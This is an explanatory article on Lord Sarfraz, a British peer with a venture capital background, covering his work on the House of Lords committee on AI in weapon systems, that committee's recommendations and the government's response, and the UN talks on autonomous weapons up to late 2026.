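# Lord Sarfraz on AI regulation, investment and autonomous weapons

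## Who is Lord Sarfraz, and what does he bring to debates on AI?

Aamer Sarfraz, Lord Sarfraz, is a British investor and Conservative politician who has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, since September 2020. He is a life peer, so no heir will inherit his title. He matters to AI policy mainly because he sat on the Lords committee that produced *Proceed with Caution*, a 2023 report on AI in weapons. He has also occasionally spoken and asked questions in Parliament about technology, regulation and investment.

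The committee studied autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can select, detect and engage targets with little or no human intervention, although governments and experts dispute the exact definition. On AI more generally, the Conservative government of the time followed what it called a pro-innovation approach. Under a March 2023 white paper, existing regulators would apply shared principles to AI, and Parliament would pass no general AI law.

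Lord Sarfraz came to both subjects from finance. The biography on his website lists a management degree from Boston University and a master's in information systems from the London School of Economics. The rest covers investing, farming, party work and charity. His published biographies mention no work as an AI researcher, a lawyer or a soldier. The main thing he can offer a debate on AI is a working knowledge of how technology companies raise money.

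### Venture capital, a listed shell company and rice

He started as an analyst in the venture capital team at 3i Group, a London-listed investment firm. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies, many of which fail, hoping a few will grow enough to cover the losses. Later he was a managing director at The Electrum Group UK, a private equity firm, and led its expansion across Europe, the Middle East and Asia. This account comes from the official citation for his peerage, the House of Lords Appointments Commission's *Aamer Sarfraz*, which, like his own biography, gives no dates for either job.

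He then joined Draper Associates, the Silicon Valley firm of the venture capitalist Tim Draper, whose early investments include Skype, Hotmail, Tesla and Baidu. The citation gives his title in 2020 as special partner, and Draper Associates' *Lord Aamer Sarfraz*, a profile from about 2023, gives it as venture partner. Neither title shows which investments he worked on.

The best documented part of his business career is Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition, which he founded in 2017. It was a blank check company, also known as a special purpose acquisition company or SPAC: a shell that sells shares to the public first and only then looks for a private business to merge with. The private business gets "a public listing, without a traditional IPO process", in the phrase of Cowen's *Definitive Business Combination Agreement with Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition, Inc* (2018). (An IPO, or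 initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017) sets out the terms. The company filed it with the US securities regulator on 25 August, when Sarfraz was chief executive. Investors would pay $10 for a unit made up of one share, a right to a tenth of another share after a merger, and half a warrant. A whole warrant would let them buy one share for $11.50. The company would put $10 per unit in a trust account. If it did not complete a merger within 12 months, or 18 with extensions, it would return the trust money to investors. The sponsor, a company connected with Sarfraz, his fellow directors and Tim Draper, would own about a fifth of the shares.

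Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition planned to raise $50 million and list on Nasdaq. Its balance sheet at 30 September 2017 totalled $58 million, which fits a sale of all 5.75 million units on offer, including the extra units reserved for the underwriters. The prospectus named North American technology companies as the likely targets for a deal, but in 2018 Sarfraz and his colleagues agreed a merger with Reebonz, an online luxury retailer that operated mostly in Asia and sold S$349 million of goods in 2017, according to SPACInsider's *Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition, Inc*.

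Because of this venture, the House of Lords Appointments Commission described him as one of the youngest founders of a Nasdaq-listed company. That description could mislead, because the company he listed was a shell holding cash, not a technology business he had built. Still, listing it would have taught him a good deal about how American public markets fund growing companies, and he has taken up the subject of private capital in the Lords.

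Sarfraz also founded Better Grain, which trains smallholder farmers in Asia, supplies them with tools and technology, and finds supermarket buyers for their rice. By 2020 it worked with more than 15,000 farmers. The commission credited the programme with average gains of 30% in farmers' income, 25% in water efficiency and 12% in crop yields, but gave no source for the figures and no comparison with farmers outside the scheme. Later biographies list him as the founder of NetZeroAg, an agricultural technology business that does similar work with tens of thousands of farmers and also aims to cut emissions.

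It is not clear whether he is still an active investor. His website describes him in the present tense as a venture partner at Draper Associates, but the biography he supplied for the OECD's *Lord Aamer Sarfraz* places venture capital and sustainable agriculture in his "earlier career". Both texts date from after his trade envoy post ended in 2024.

### Party treasurer, peer and trade envoy

Sarfraz was a treasurer of the Conservative Party, a fundraising post he held during the 2019 general election. He also advised the party leadership on outreach. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, nominated him for a peerage in the 2019 Dissolution Honours, the list of appointments made after Parliament is dissolved for an election. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Sarfraz*, he entered the Lords on 8 September 2020. At 38, he was its third youngest member.

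"I owe my appointment to Prime Minister Boris Johnson," Lord Sarfraz told an interviewer for the British Pakistan Foundation's *Spotlight on Lord Sarfraz*, adding that he had joined the Conservative Party without knowing anyone in it. He came to the Lords through party service and with a business background, rather than being sought out for expertise in technology. His interest in AI policy shows up later, in the committees he joined.

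From 2022 to 2024 he was the Prime Minister's Trade Envoy to Singapore, serving under three prime ministers. Trade envoys are parliamentarians who promote trade and investment with a particular country, but they are not ministers. Since 1 August 2025 he has been chancellor of the University of East London, a role Lord Sarfraz (2025) described as being an ambassador for the university.

### Committees and ties to the armed forces

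Much of the detailed work of the Lords happens in select committees, which are cross-party groups of members that take evidence on a subject. Members question ministers, officials, academics and companies, usually in public, and then agree a report with recommendations, which the government need not accept. Sarfraz has sat on three select committees, one of them twice. UK Parliament's *Lord Sarfraz*, the official record of his memberships, gives the dates.

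| Committee | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Committee | 28 January 2021 | 28 April 2022 |
| AI in Weapon Systems Committee | 30 March 2023 | 23 November 2023 |
| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | 12 June 2023 | 30 May 2024 |
| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (second term) | 5 September 2024 | 27 January 2026 |

Soon after joining the Science and Technology Committee, he told the British Pakistan Foundation that the committee met weekly and was then studying batteries and fuel cells, and that he especially liked the evidence sessions. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy draws members from both Houses. His membership has a gap in the summer of 2024 that spans the July general election. He sat on the weapons committee and the security committee at the same time for more than five months of 2023, when AI and defence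 took up most of his committee work.

He has also belonged to all-party parliamentary groups, informal clubs of members with a shared interest and no power to call witnesses or hold the government to account. He co-chaired one on sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Sarfraz* lists that group among his former memberships, along with one on the metaverse and "Web 3.0", a label for internet services built on blockchains.

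His knowledge of the armed forces comes from courses and visits. In September 2021 he joined an introductory course at the Defence Academy, where 22 MPs and peers heard lectures on defence policy, acquisition and crisis response (Lord Sarfraz, 2021). He is also a graduate of the Royal Navy strand of the Armed Forces Parliamentary Scheme, which gives members of Parliament some experience of service life, and of the Royal College of Defence Studies, which teaches strategy to senior officers and officials.

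In September 2025 Lord Sarfraz (2025) announced that the King had approved his appointment as honorary colonel of 31 Signal Squadron. The squadron is a communications unit that supports the army's 3rd Division and is part of a yeomanry signal regiment in the City of London. An honorary colonel supports and represents a unit but does not command it. In that role he attended Defence Cyber Marvel 2026, a multinational cyber defence exercise in Singapore. This gives him more contact with the armed forces than most civilians have, but not experience of designing, buying or using a weapon.

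### Declared interests

Peers may keep outside jobs but must register them, because the public needs to know what they are. Sarfraz has defended the arrangement, telling the British Pakistan Foundation that the chamber sits in the afternoons so that members can do other work in the mornings. He said, "These outside experiences bring diverse perspectives to debates in the chamber."

The fullest account of Lord Sarfraz's business interests is his entry in the register of interests from the House of Lords (2023), which appears from its contents to describe them at about the turn of 2022. He registered six directorships: three in agribusiness, two in Draper Oakwood venture capital companies and one in a holding company. He was paid as chief executive of Better Grain Holdings, venture partner at Draper Associates and adviser to Indus Basin Holdings, an agriculture and natural resources business.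 Apart from the companies he ran, his shareholdings included Electrum Ltd, which explores for precious metals. He was also an unpaid director of Mineable Ltd, a battery recycling company.

The entry lists no defence company and no company described as an AI business. This offers limited reassurance, because the register omits shareholdings below a certain value and names Draper Associates but not the companies it invests in. The entry also predates his time on the weapons committee by more than a year, so it does not show what he held then or what he holds today.

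By about 2023, Lord Sarfraz was an adviser to C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, and DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, though only his later biographies mention these roles. Both companies trade on the New York Stock Exchange. His Draper Associates profile lists both roles alongside his membership of the AI in Weapon Systems Committee, so he appears to have advised an AI company while helping to examine military AI. It also lists him as a commissioner of PT VKTR Teknologi Mobilitas, a company on the Indonesian stock exchange. Lords rules permit this kind of work, and no public evidence connects it with anything he said on the committee, but his advisory roles are relevant when weighing his remarks on technology companies.

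Members must also declare a relevant interest when they speak. Sarfraz did so on 14 December 2023, in a speech on the Royal Navy's role in enforcing sanctions. After mentioning the navy's two patrol vessels in the Indo-Pacific, he told the House that he was trade envoy to Singapore. Parallel Parliament's *North Korea* (2023) reproduces the debate.

### How far his parliamentary record reveals his views

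A speech in the chamber is the best evidence of what a peer thinks, because the peer chooses the subject and the words, and Hansard, the official report of debates, prints them under the peer's name. But speeches can be short, which leaves little room for qualifications or for answering the other side. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Sarfraz Alert Sample* lists Sarfraz's contribution to a debate on the UK's demographic future on 11 December 2025 at 549 words.

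An oral question in the chamber can also express an opinion, because members often make a statement before asking the question. When Sarfraz asked about Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh semiconductor plant, he first reminded the House what a publicly funded project there was meant to achieve, and a reader can quote that statement as his.

Questions to a committee witness need more careful interpretation. Committee members commonly share out the questions beforehand, with help from staff, so a peer may be asking a question somebody else wrote. Even when Lord Sarfraz's question is his own, he may put a claim to a witness to hear it rebutted. The question then shows what he thought worth asking, but it is stronger evidence of his own view if he presses the point after the answer or introduces it with his own experience.

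Written questions reveal the least about a member's opinions, because they follow a formula: the member asks what assessment ministers have made of some matter, and a minister replies in writing. On 9 December 2024 Sarfraz asked in this way about the use of copyrighted work to train AI systems, and about copyright in art that people make with AI. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied for the government that it had opened a consultation. The exchange shows that Sarfraz was interested in AI and copyright, but not whether he sides with the artists or the AI companies.

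Another reason votes are a poor guide is that peers who belong to a party mostly vote with it. UK Parliament's *Voting record* lists 430 votes by Sarfraz up to February 2026. None of the latest twenty, from July 2025 onwards, is about AI; they concern employment rights, renting, aviation fuel, newspaper ownership, the Diego Garcia military base and hereditary peers.

A select committee's report is hard to use as evidence of one member's views, because the members agree the text together. Any given sentence may be Lord Sarfraz's idea, a colleague's, or a compromise he accepted.

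## What did the Lords committee on AI in weapons recommend, and what came of it?

The House of Lords set up its Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had suggested the inquiry, and Lord Lisvane, a peer with no party, chaired it. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee questioned 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. The committee published its report on 1 December 2023 as HL Paper 16. Sarfraz's membership had ended eight days earlier, but committees agree their text before they publish it, so he may still have taken part in the final decisions.

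Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that submitted evidence, complained that all the committee's members came from the core of Britain's political and military establishment. The committee accepted that AI could make weapons faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties, and it asked the government to fund research to find out whether it would. The Ministry of Defence had promised in 2022 to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" in its use of AI, but the committee found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", according to *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), an official UK Parliament summary.

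The report contains 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations. Lisvane opened a debate on it in April 2024 and picked out four priorities: international rules, a definition of AWS, human control and defence procurement. The official summary also has four, but it lists nuclear weapons separately and leaves out procurement. By then, the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) had answered every point in the report.

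### International rules and nuclear weapons

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to AWS. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. The committee was concerned that states do not agree on what an autonomous system must be able to do to comply. It therefore called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" that would set the criteria, prohibit systems that do not meet them and keep moral decisions with people. The committee would accept either a treaty or a non-binding statement of how existing law applies.

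The government declined, and the Ministry of Defence replied that existing law was enough because it covers all weapons, whatever technology they use. In the April debate the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, went further and said that a swift agreement "would be a gift to our adversaries". He expected states that ignore the law to use new rules to hold back research by states that obey it.

Minto's argument has some force against a badly drafted treaty, but it would apply equally to the humanitarian law that Britain already supports, since Britain's adversaries can break that too. It also does not solve the committee's problem, because a general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants gives engineers no standard for how reliably a targeting system must do so before anyone may use it.

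Ministers did want international talks to continue. In March 2023 the UK co-sponsored draft articles at the UN on weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In November it accepted a new mandate for a UN expert group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument", which left the instrument's legal status open.

The committee wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to the forces. Lisvane acknowledged that machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence and protect networks from cyberattack. He weighed these uses against the loss of time for decisions in a crisis and the danger that an enemy might hack a system or corrupt its training data. He also noted that officials might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

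The government promised that people would keep political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and it urged other nuclear states to promise the same. This is a weaker commitment than the one the committee sought, because a prime minister could make the final decision personally and still rely on a mistaken warning from an AI system. Lisvane accepted in an interview with Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI may feed into decisions at times of tension, but he warned against handing the decisions themselves to AI. It would be hard for any ban to define where intelligence gathering ends and nuclear command begins.

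### Defining an autonomous weapon

Britain had no operational definition of AWS, which surprised the committee. The Ministry of Defence had explained in evidence that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that a narrow definition would soon be out of date. The committee thought this a poor reason and offered two definitions of its own:

- A fully autonomous system is one that, after activation, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" with no further action from an operator.
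- A partially autonomous system has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or engaging a target.

Phalanx, a gun that defends most of the Royal Navy's major ships at close range, is a good test of the wording. UK Defence Journal reported that experts had discussed it at one of the committee's evidence sessions. Lord Hamilton, a committee member and former defence minister, told the House that the crew can operate the gun by hand or switch it to a fully automatic mode, in which it identifies objects coming towards the ship and opens fire. He said he would be surprised if the navy was not using the automatic mode in the Red Sea, where Houthi missiles were a constant threat.

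The committee's definition depends on what a system *can* do after activation, so Phalanx appears to be fully autonomous even when a sailor is operating it by hand. A lawyer might object that shooting down a missile with nobody aboard is not "lethal force". Yet Minto told the House that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Had he adopted the committee's definition, he would have had to withdraw that statement or explain why Phalanx is an exception. Without a definition, nobody can check the statement, and Clement-Jones argued in the debate that this is what allows ministers to make it.

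The same gun shows why the government resisted a definition. The Ministry of Defence feared that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the first step towards a ban. A ban might catch "even systems prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice", because of what they could do if someone changed the settings. Few people want to ban a gun that protects sailors from missiles. According to Hamilton, even witnesses from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, told the committee that their case did not apply to Phalanx.

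But the committee had proposed banning only systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, not everything that met its definition, and the ministry conceded that the committee did not intend a definition to lead to a ban. The ministry worried mainly about how others would use the wording, which is a good reason to draft a definition carefully but a weak reason not to have one.

Not having a definition also has drawbacks. Lord Browne, a committee member and former Labour defence secretary, reminded the House of evidence from Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor who studies the ethics of technology. She had warned that loose definitions let unscrupulous states build autonomous weapons without calling them that.

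### Human control through a weapon's whole life

The committee reasoned that a court can try a commander but not a machine, so somebody must have enough control over a weapon to be accountable for what it does. The control needed depends on the operator's training, how complex and transparent the system is, and where and for how long it operates. The committee therefore asked for human control at every stage from design to deployment, above all in selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted operators to understand a system well enough to override it.

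Earl Attlee, who was not on the committee, gave the House an example of what can go wrong. A drone finds an enemy battalion with its armoured vehicles parked close together in the open, without camouflage, and its soldiers sitting around campfires some way off. An officer who had read that morning's intelligence would hold fire, realising that the unit had given up, but an AI system might identify it only as a battalion.

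The committee asked for standards for testing weapons before they enter service, though it acknowledged that it may be impossible to test an autonomous weapon system against every situation it could meet. It also wanted the government to set thresholds for repeating Article 36 reviews, in which a state examines whether a new weapon is lawful, because a system that goes on learning, unlike an ordinary shell, changes after its review.

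Ministers accepted most of this. They committed to "meaningful human control" and agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The Ministry of Defence said a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon, but it gave no threshold for what counts as a material change.

The agreement on human control is also looser than it sounds. The ministry's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", includes testing a system, training its operators and setting its limits long before an attack, and investigating afterwards. An air defence system at sea might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. That makes sense for Phalanx, whose crew may have only seconds to react. But under this definition the ministry could also say a weapon was under meaningful human control when no person had approved the particular shot. The committee wanted a minimum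 level of involvement, but neither it nor the ministry said what that should be.

The ministry acted quickly on one recommendation. The committee had found that the ministry's AI ethics panel worked with too little transparency, and by the April debate the ministry had published the panel's membership, its terms of reference and the minutes of all six meetings.

### Buying software as well as hardware

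Procurement was the priority closest to Sarfraz's background in technology investment. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that he was present on 7 September 2023 when the committee questioned James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement.

Witnesses told the committee that the Ministry of Defence bought things slowly and with too little accountability, and that it lacked expertise in software and data. A buyer of AI needs that expertise for years after delivery, because the product and the conditions it works in keep changing. The committee wanted the ministry to set clear criteria for each system in advance, monitor it in service with regular independent audits, and require developers to support it throughout its life. It also proposed that an independent committee of experienced executives overhaul the ministry's procurement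 process.

Staffing made the problem worse, because the ministry has to use civil service pay grades and paid AI specialists around half of what businesses did. The committee suggested new pay scales or secondments from private companies.

The government agreed that it needed significant change and pointed to Commercial X, a unit it had created to speed up digital purchases. It said it would "examine options" for bringing in outside expertise, perhaps through an independent body. It conceded that it might not be able to compete on pay, and proposed to attract staff through allowances, more staff exchanges with industry and the appeal of public service. These plans included no new pay scale and no date for an independent body.

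Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, doubted that officials used to working with BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin could deal with Silicon Valley. He admitted that the committee had also struggled to keep up. Its report mentioned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, only in a single footnote, and did not mention Anduril, a Californian maker of AI weapons.

### How members read their own report

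The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Sarfraz did not speak, but the transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2024) is unusually useful for judging his record because several of his colleagues on the committee explained how far they agreed with the report.

Hamilton spoke most frankly, saying he had signed up to the passage on humanitarian law but was "not as much in support of this as perhaps I should be". He was certain that nothing would come of it, because the committee had heard clear evidence that states did not agree on tightening the law. He had also feared that his colleagues would be Luddites, and was relieved that they were not. Clement-Jones, who had agreed the same text, told the House that Britain should lead in establishing new international law. Both men may have been able to accept the recommendation partly because it left open whether the instrument should be binding.

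Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, worried about the report's title, *Proceed with Caution*. He could not remember whether Lisvane had imposed it or the whole committee had chosen it, and he asked the minister to make sure that "undue caution" did not hold back progress. He thought many of the expert witnesses had been too negative. He said the members had come to see that Western armed forces already regulate lethal force remarkably well. Houghton also declared that he advised three companies with an interest in AI for defence, including Thales, which is relevant to how much weight to give his impatience.

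They also differed over the government's reply. Lisvane gave it "two cheers" and listed six points he welcomed. Mitchell called it "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", and said that ministers had ignored his request for a formal way to keep the report up to date. He also feared that they had not heard about secondments, which was a little harsh, since the reply promised more exchange of staff with industry.

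Hamilton had agreed to a recommendation that he thought would achieve nothing. Sarfraz's membership of the committee and his silence in the debate don't show whether he had similar doubts about any part of the report.

### British policy and the UN talks in late 2026

In the April debate, Labour's spokeswoman, Baroness Anderson, said that the lack of an agreed definition must make it harder to work with allies and industry. Labour took office in July 2024, but the change of government made little visible difference on international rules. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared that the UN expert group's draft was ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them, although it had repeatedly called the group its preferred forum (Moyes, 2025, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*).

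On 22 October 2026, Britain again did not join when an Irish-led group of 50 states asked for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Two days earlier, Uma Kumaran had answered a written question for the Foreign Office about how Britain was working with others to regulate military AI. Her reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), lists a UN resolution, work with NATO and a series of international conferences on responsible military AI, but does not mention a treaty.

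At home, the government has emphasised building capability. It published its long-delayed Defence Investment Plan in the summer of 2026, around the time Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that by October the new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI".

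It is hard to establish how much Britain spends on AWS. The committee had asked for annual figures on defence AI, but the Ministry of Defence answered that it could not easily separate the cost of AI from that of the rest of a system, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. Minto gave the Lords some figures in April 2024: more than £54 million on AI research in the latest financial year, £115 million over three years, and perhaps £400 million on activities beyond pure research. These figures cover AI across defence, most of which has nothing to do with autonomous weapons.

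Campaigners have meanwhile turned to targeting. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties in British plans, and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody outside the ministry can find out whether AI reduces casualties, as the committee hoped it might.

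The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The expert group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026 with a final report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called "significantly watered down". The group did produce a definition, covering weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without the need to refer the issue to a human being", which is close to what the Lords committee had proposed for fully autonomous systems. More than 70 states now support the group's draft as a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

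The decision fell to a conference in Geneva that ran from 16 November into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) describes the last night of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press described much the same outcome in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States will work for two more years on a possible accord, with a target of 2028 and no commitment to make it binding.

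## What has Lord Sarfraz himself said about AI in defence?

Lord Sarfraz spoke most directly about AI in weapons when he questioned the committee's witnesses in 2023. At four sessions between April and June, he asked who checks the data, who supplies the software, and whether the Ministry of Defence has people who can judge either. He spoke about ethics and human control in two talks in 2024, but his office's account of each is only a sentence or two long.

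### Who checks the data

An AI system learns from a dataset, a large collection of examples, and its mistakes often come from that data. On 29 June 2023, at the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, Lord Sarfraz asked Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whether enough work was going into auditing datasets. Nolan replied that few sizeable military datasets exist, and that the armed forces that collected them keep them private. She added that civilian collections of faces or English text might be of little use in a weapon, and that combat is too rare to supply much data.

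This did not quite answer his question, so he asked more generally whether enough outside auditors were checking datasets. Nolan said that individual researchers did most of this work and that it was "patchwork". Lord Sarfraz then asked why the big auditing firms were not involved. "Nobody is paying them to do it," she said, adding that they probably lacked the skills.

If she was right, the obstacle is partly a lack of demand for audits, and a defence ministry could create that demand by making an audit a condition of its contracts. The auditor would still need access to secret data and a standard to audit against.

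Sarfraz had raised the same subject ten weeks earlier, when the AI in Weapon Systems Committee met on 20 April. He first declared that he was a venture capital investor and was on the advisory board of C3.ai, an AI company. He then suggested that satellite, weather and sensor data would be accurate and unbiased, and asked where the risk of bias lay.

Courtney Bowman of Palantir, an American data analysis company that works with armed forces, rejected the premise, saying that no data is free of bias because every sensor records the world from a particular position or in a particular part of the spectrum. Bowman thought a buyer needed procedures for checking data from collection through to testing, and for maintaining the system afterwards.

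Sarfraz asked whether there was any mechanism for auditing data, or whether there should be. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, did not know of one and doubted that it would work. He said that people do not agree on what makes data fair, and that because surprise is an advantage in war, nobody can say in advance which data a weapon will need. Later in the session, Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu mentioned several software tools that test data for bias, including one made by a colleague, but said they were no substitute for judgement.

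Sarfraz also asked which datasets should cause the most concern. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe picked out data about people. He said a weapon that has to identify threats from faces in a crowded city raises far more questions of bias than a ship shooting down a missile. He also warned that an enemy could tamper with an unbiased dataset.

Payne's objection is a good one against any general certificate of fairness, but weaker against narrower checks. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, gave an example when the AI in Weapon Systems Committee questioned the ministry on 7 September. If every picture used to train a tank recognition system shows a tank against dark green European countryside, the system may miss the same tank in a desert or the Arctic. An auditor could spot that gap in the training pictures without settling any argument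 about fairness.

The ministry's remedy was to add synthetic data, in this case artificial pictures of the tank in other landscapes. Copinger-Symes accepted that nobody could eliminate bias completely. Lord Mitchell had raised the subject of training data. Sarfraz was present, but the transcript records no question from him.

### A dog that looked like a cat

Sarfraz's most revealing contribution on 29 June was a remark he made after Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explained how software identifies an image. The software does arithmetic on the pixels, gives each category a score and picks the highest. In her example, it classified a cat as a dog. She feared that a weapon would make the same kind of mistake in war, and that people on the ground would report dead civilians while the weapon's own record showed a correctly calculated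 military target.

Sarfraz pointed out that humans also mistake dogs for cats: "The other day I saw a dog that I thought was a cat." Yusef replied, "I assume you did not shoot it."

It was a joke, but it reflects a serious argument that a machine only has to do better than the people who would otherwise do the job. Dear had made that case in full in April. He wanted to test people in a simulator, count how often they attacked the wrong target or missed the right one, and test the machine the same way. If the machine made fewer errors of both kinds, he thought it would be unethical *not* to delegate authority to it, which is a much stronger claim than Sarfraz made.

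Yusef's reply also has a serious point, because a mistake about a dog does no harm and leaves time for a second look. Earlier that morning, she had argued that human error remains even when nobody is operating the weapon, because people choose and label the data it learns from. If she and Sarfraz labelled the same data, she said, her "80% accuracy" and his might mean different things. That is a good reason for the audits he went on to ask about.

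### Depending on large suppliers

Sarfraz began his other question on 20 April by referring to videos of Royal Marines flying between platforms in jet packs developed by an early-stage business. He expected military AI to be different, with large technology companies supplying whole platforms. He asked Bowman whether the armed forces might get locked in to a few big suppliers because switching would cost too much, and how to encourage more variety. This question is better evidence of his thinking than most of his questions, because it includes his own forecast.

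Sarfraz pointed out that Bowman worked for the kind of company he had in mind. The answer was to use open standards, common data formats and software interfaces that let a customer move from one system to another, so that the best systems would win on merit. These measures would help with lock-in but would do less for small companies, since a start-up with a compatible product can still run out of money before it wins a contract.

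Dear said that defence companies hold back investment until they can see that the ministry intends to buy. By the time the ministry invites bids, he said, the technology has moved on, so it ends up buying "yesterday's technology tomorrow". He wanted the ministry to announce the result it was after and how much it would pay, then let companies compete.

By September, Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, could tell the committee that a new process had cut the average time to agree a contract from around 240 days to 120. The shorter wait gives small companies a better chance of surviving until a contract is agreed.

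Sarfraz had declared earlier in the session that he was a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists stand to gain when governments buy from young companies. His question was still worth asking, because a ministry that cannot change supplier has little bargaining power over price or how quickly the supplier fixes a fault.

### People the ministry cannot hire

On 11 May the AI in Weapon Systems Committee questioned Sir Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London. Sarfraz asked what expertise the Ministry of Defence needed in-house to choose suppliers and partners well. He said that the ministry had some great technologists, but that private companies could tempt them with high pay, home working and "bean bags, sleep pods, granola dispensers".

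Freedman suggested looking at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It appears able to pay more than other parts of government, offers intellectually exciting work, and takes people back after a spell in business. He favoured partnerships with companies in many areas, though he did not claim to know how much work the ministry should do itself. He thought it vital to have officials with enough competence and authority to assess what contractors were offering. Otherwise the ministry might pay companies for work that interested them and would have happened anyway. In September Lincoln said digital specialists could now earn about 10% extra, though he conceded this would not match private pay.

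Sarfraz raised a different aspect of the problem on 8 June, when the AI in Weapon Systems Committee heard from Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, an AI researcher who had worked at the ministry, had just told members that AI was overhyped and was applied statistics with more data and computing power.

Sarfraz replied that the hype had itself made a difference by drawing many more people into open-source AI, in which developers publish their code for others to use and improve. He suggested that, as a result, some of the cleverest technologists in the world were people who might not pass security vetting, and asked how Sedwill had engaged with people like that.

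Sedwill called this a great question but mostly didn't answer it. He talked instead about engineers who had refused to work on defence for ethical reasons, and suspected that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed some minds. But Nolan, who had left Google over a Pentagon AI project called Project Maven, was still campaigning for legal limits on autonomous weapons 16 months after the invasion.

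On vetting, Sedwill said that secure areas would make up only a small part of the work. He expected most military AI to start as civilian software, with defence features added later. A programmer who could never get a security clearance might therefore contribute to a weapon without entering the ministry. That partly answers Sarfraz, but it makes the ministry's own staff more important, because they would have to check code written by people the ministry would not employ.

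All these are questions a buyer would ask. The ministry cannot build most of its own AI, so it has to find out whether the data is sound, whether it could change supplier, and whether its staff understand the product. An investor would ask much the same about a company. Sarfraz did not ask about the definition of an autonomous weapon, humanitarian law or nuclear command at these four sessions, but his colleagues covered those subjects at length and he may have seen no need to. He returned to data audits after a discouraging first answer, which suggests he cared about them, but he did not say what an audit should test or who should pay for it.

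### Conference talks and a speech on defence policy

In March 2024 Lord Sarfraz (2024) gave a talk called "AI and the Battlefield of the Future" at AI UK, an event hosted by the Alan Turing Institute. According to his office's one-sentence summary, he discussed ethics, security, technology and international collaboration, "including the prohibition of AI in nuclear command", the need for a clear definition of AWS, and human control.

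This closely follows the committee's report, published less than four months earlier, and covers three of the four themes in Parliament's official summary of that report: nuclear weapons, a definition and human control. The match is weaker on the fourth theme, international rules, because Sarfraz's office mentions no new instrument, only "international collaboration", which the government also supported. He may have argued for new rules in the talk itself, but his office's summary does not show it.

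The summary is also less specific than the report about a definition: Sarfraz's office says only that it should be clear, whereas the committee wanted one that did not depend on any particular technology, according to UK Parliament.

The summary does not include data audits, suppliers or recruitment, the subjects he had pursued with witnesses, even though procurement was a large part of the committee's report. He may have come to care more about ethics and control after months of hearing evidence, or he may have been presenting the committee's main conclusions to people who had not read them. The talk is still the clearest sign that he publicly supported those conclusions, since he did not speak when the Lords debated the report a month later.

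Lord Sarfraz (2024) spoke again on 12 June 2024, at the AI Summit London, about the opportunity and challenges of AI in defence and national security. His office lists the main topics as "ethics, scrutiny, use cases and risks". The mention of opportunity and use cases suggests that he discussed benefits as well as dangers, but the description doesn't show which uses he favoured or whether he supported autonomous weapons.

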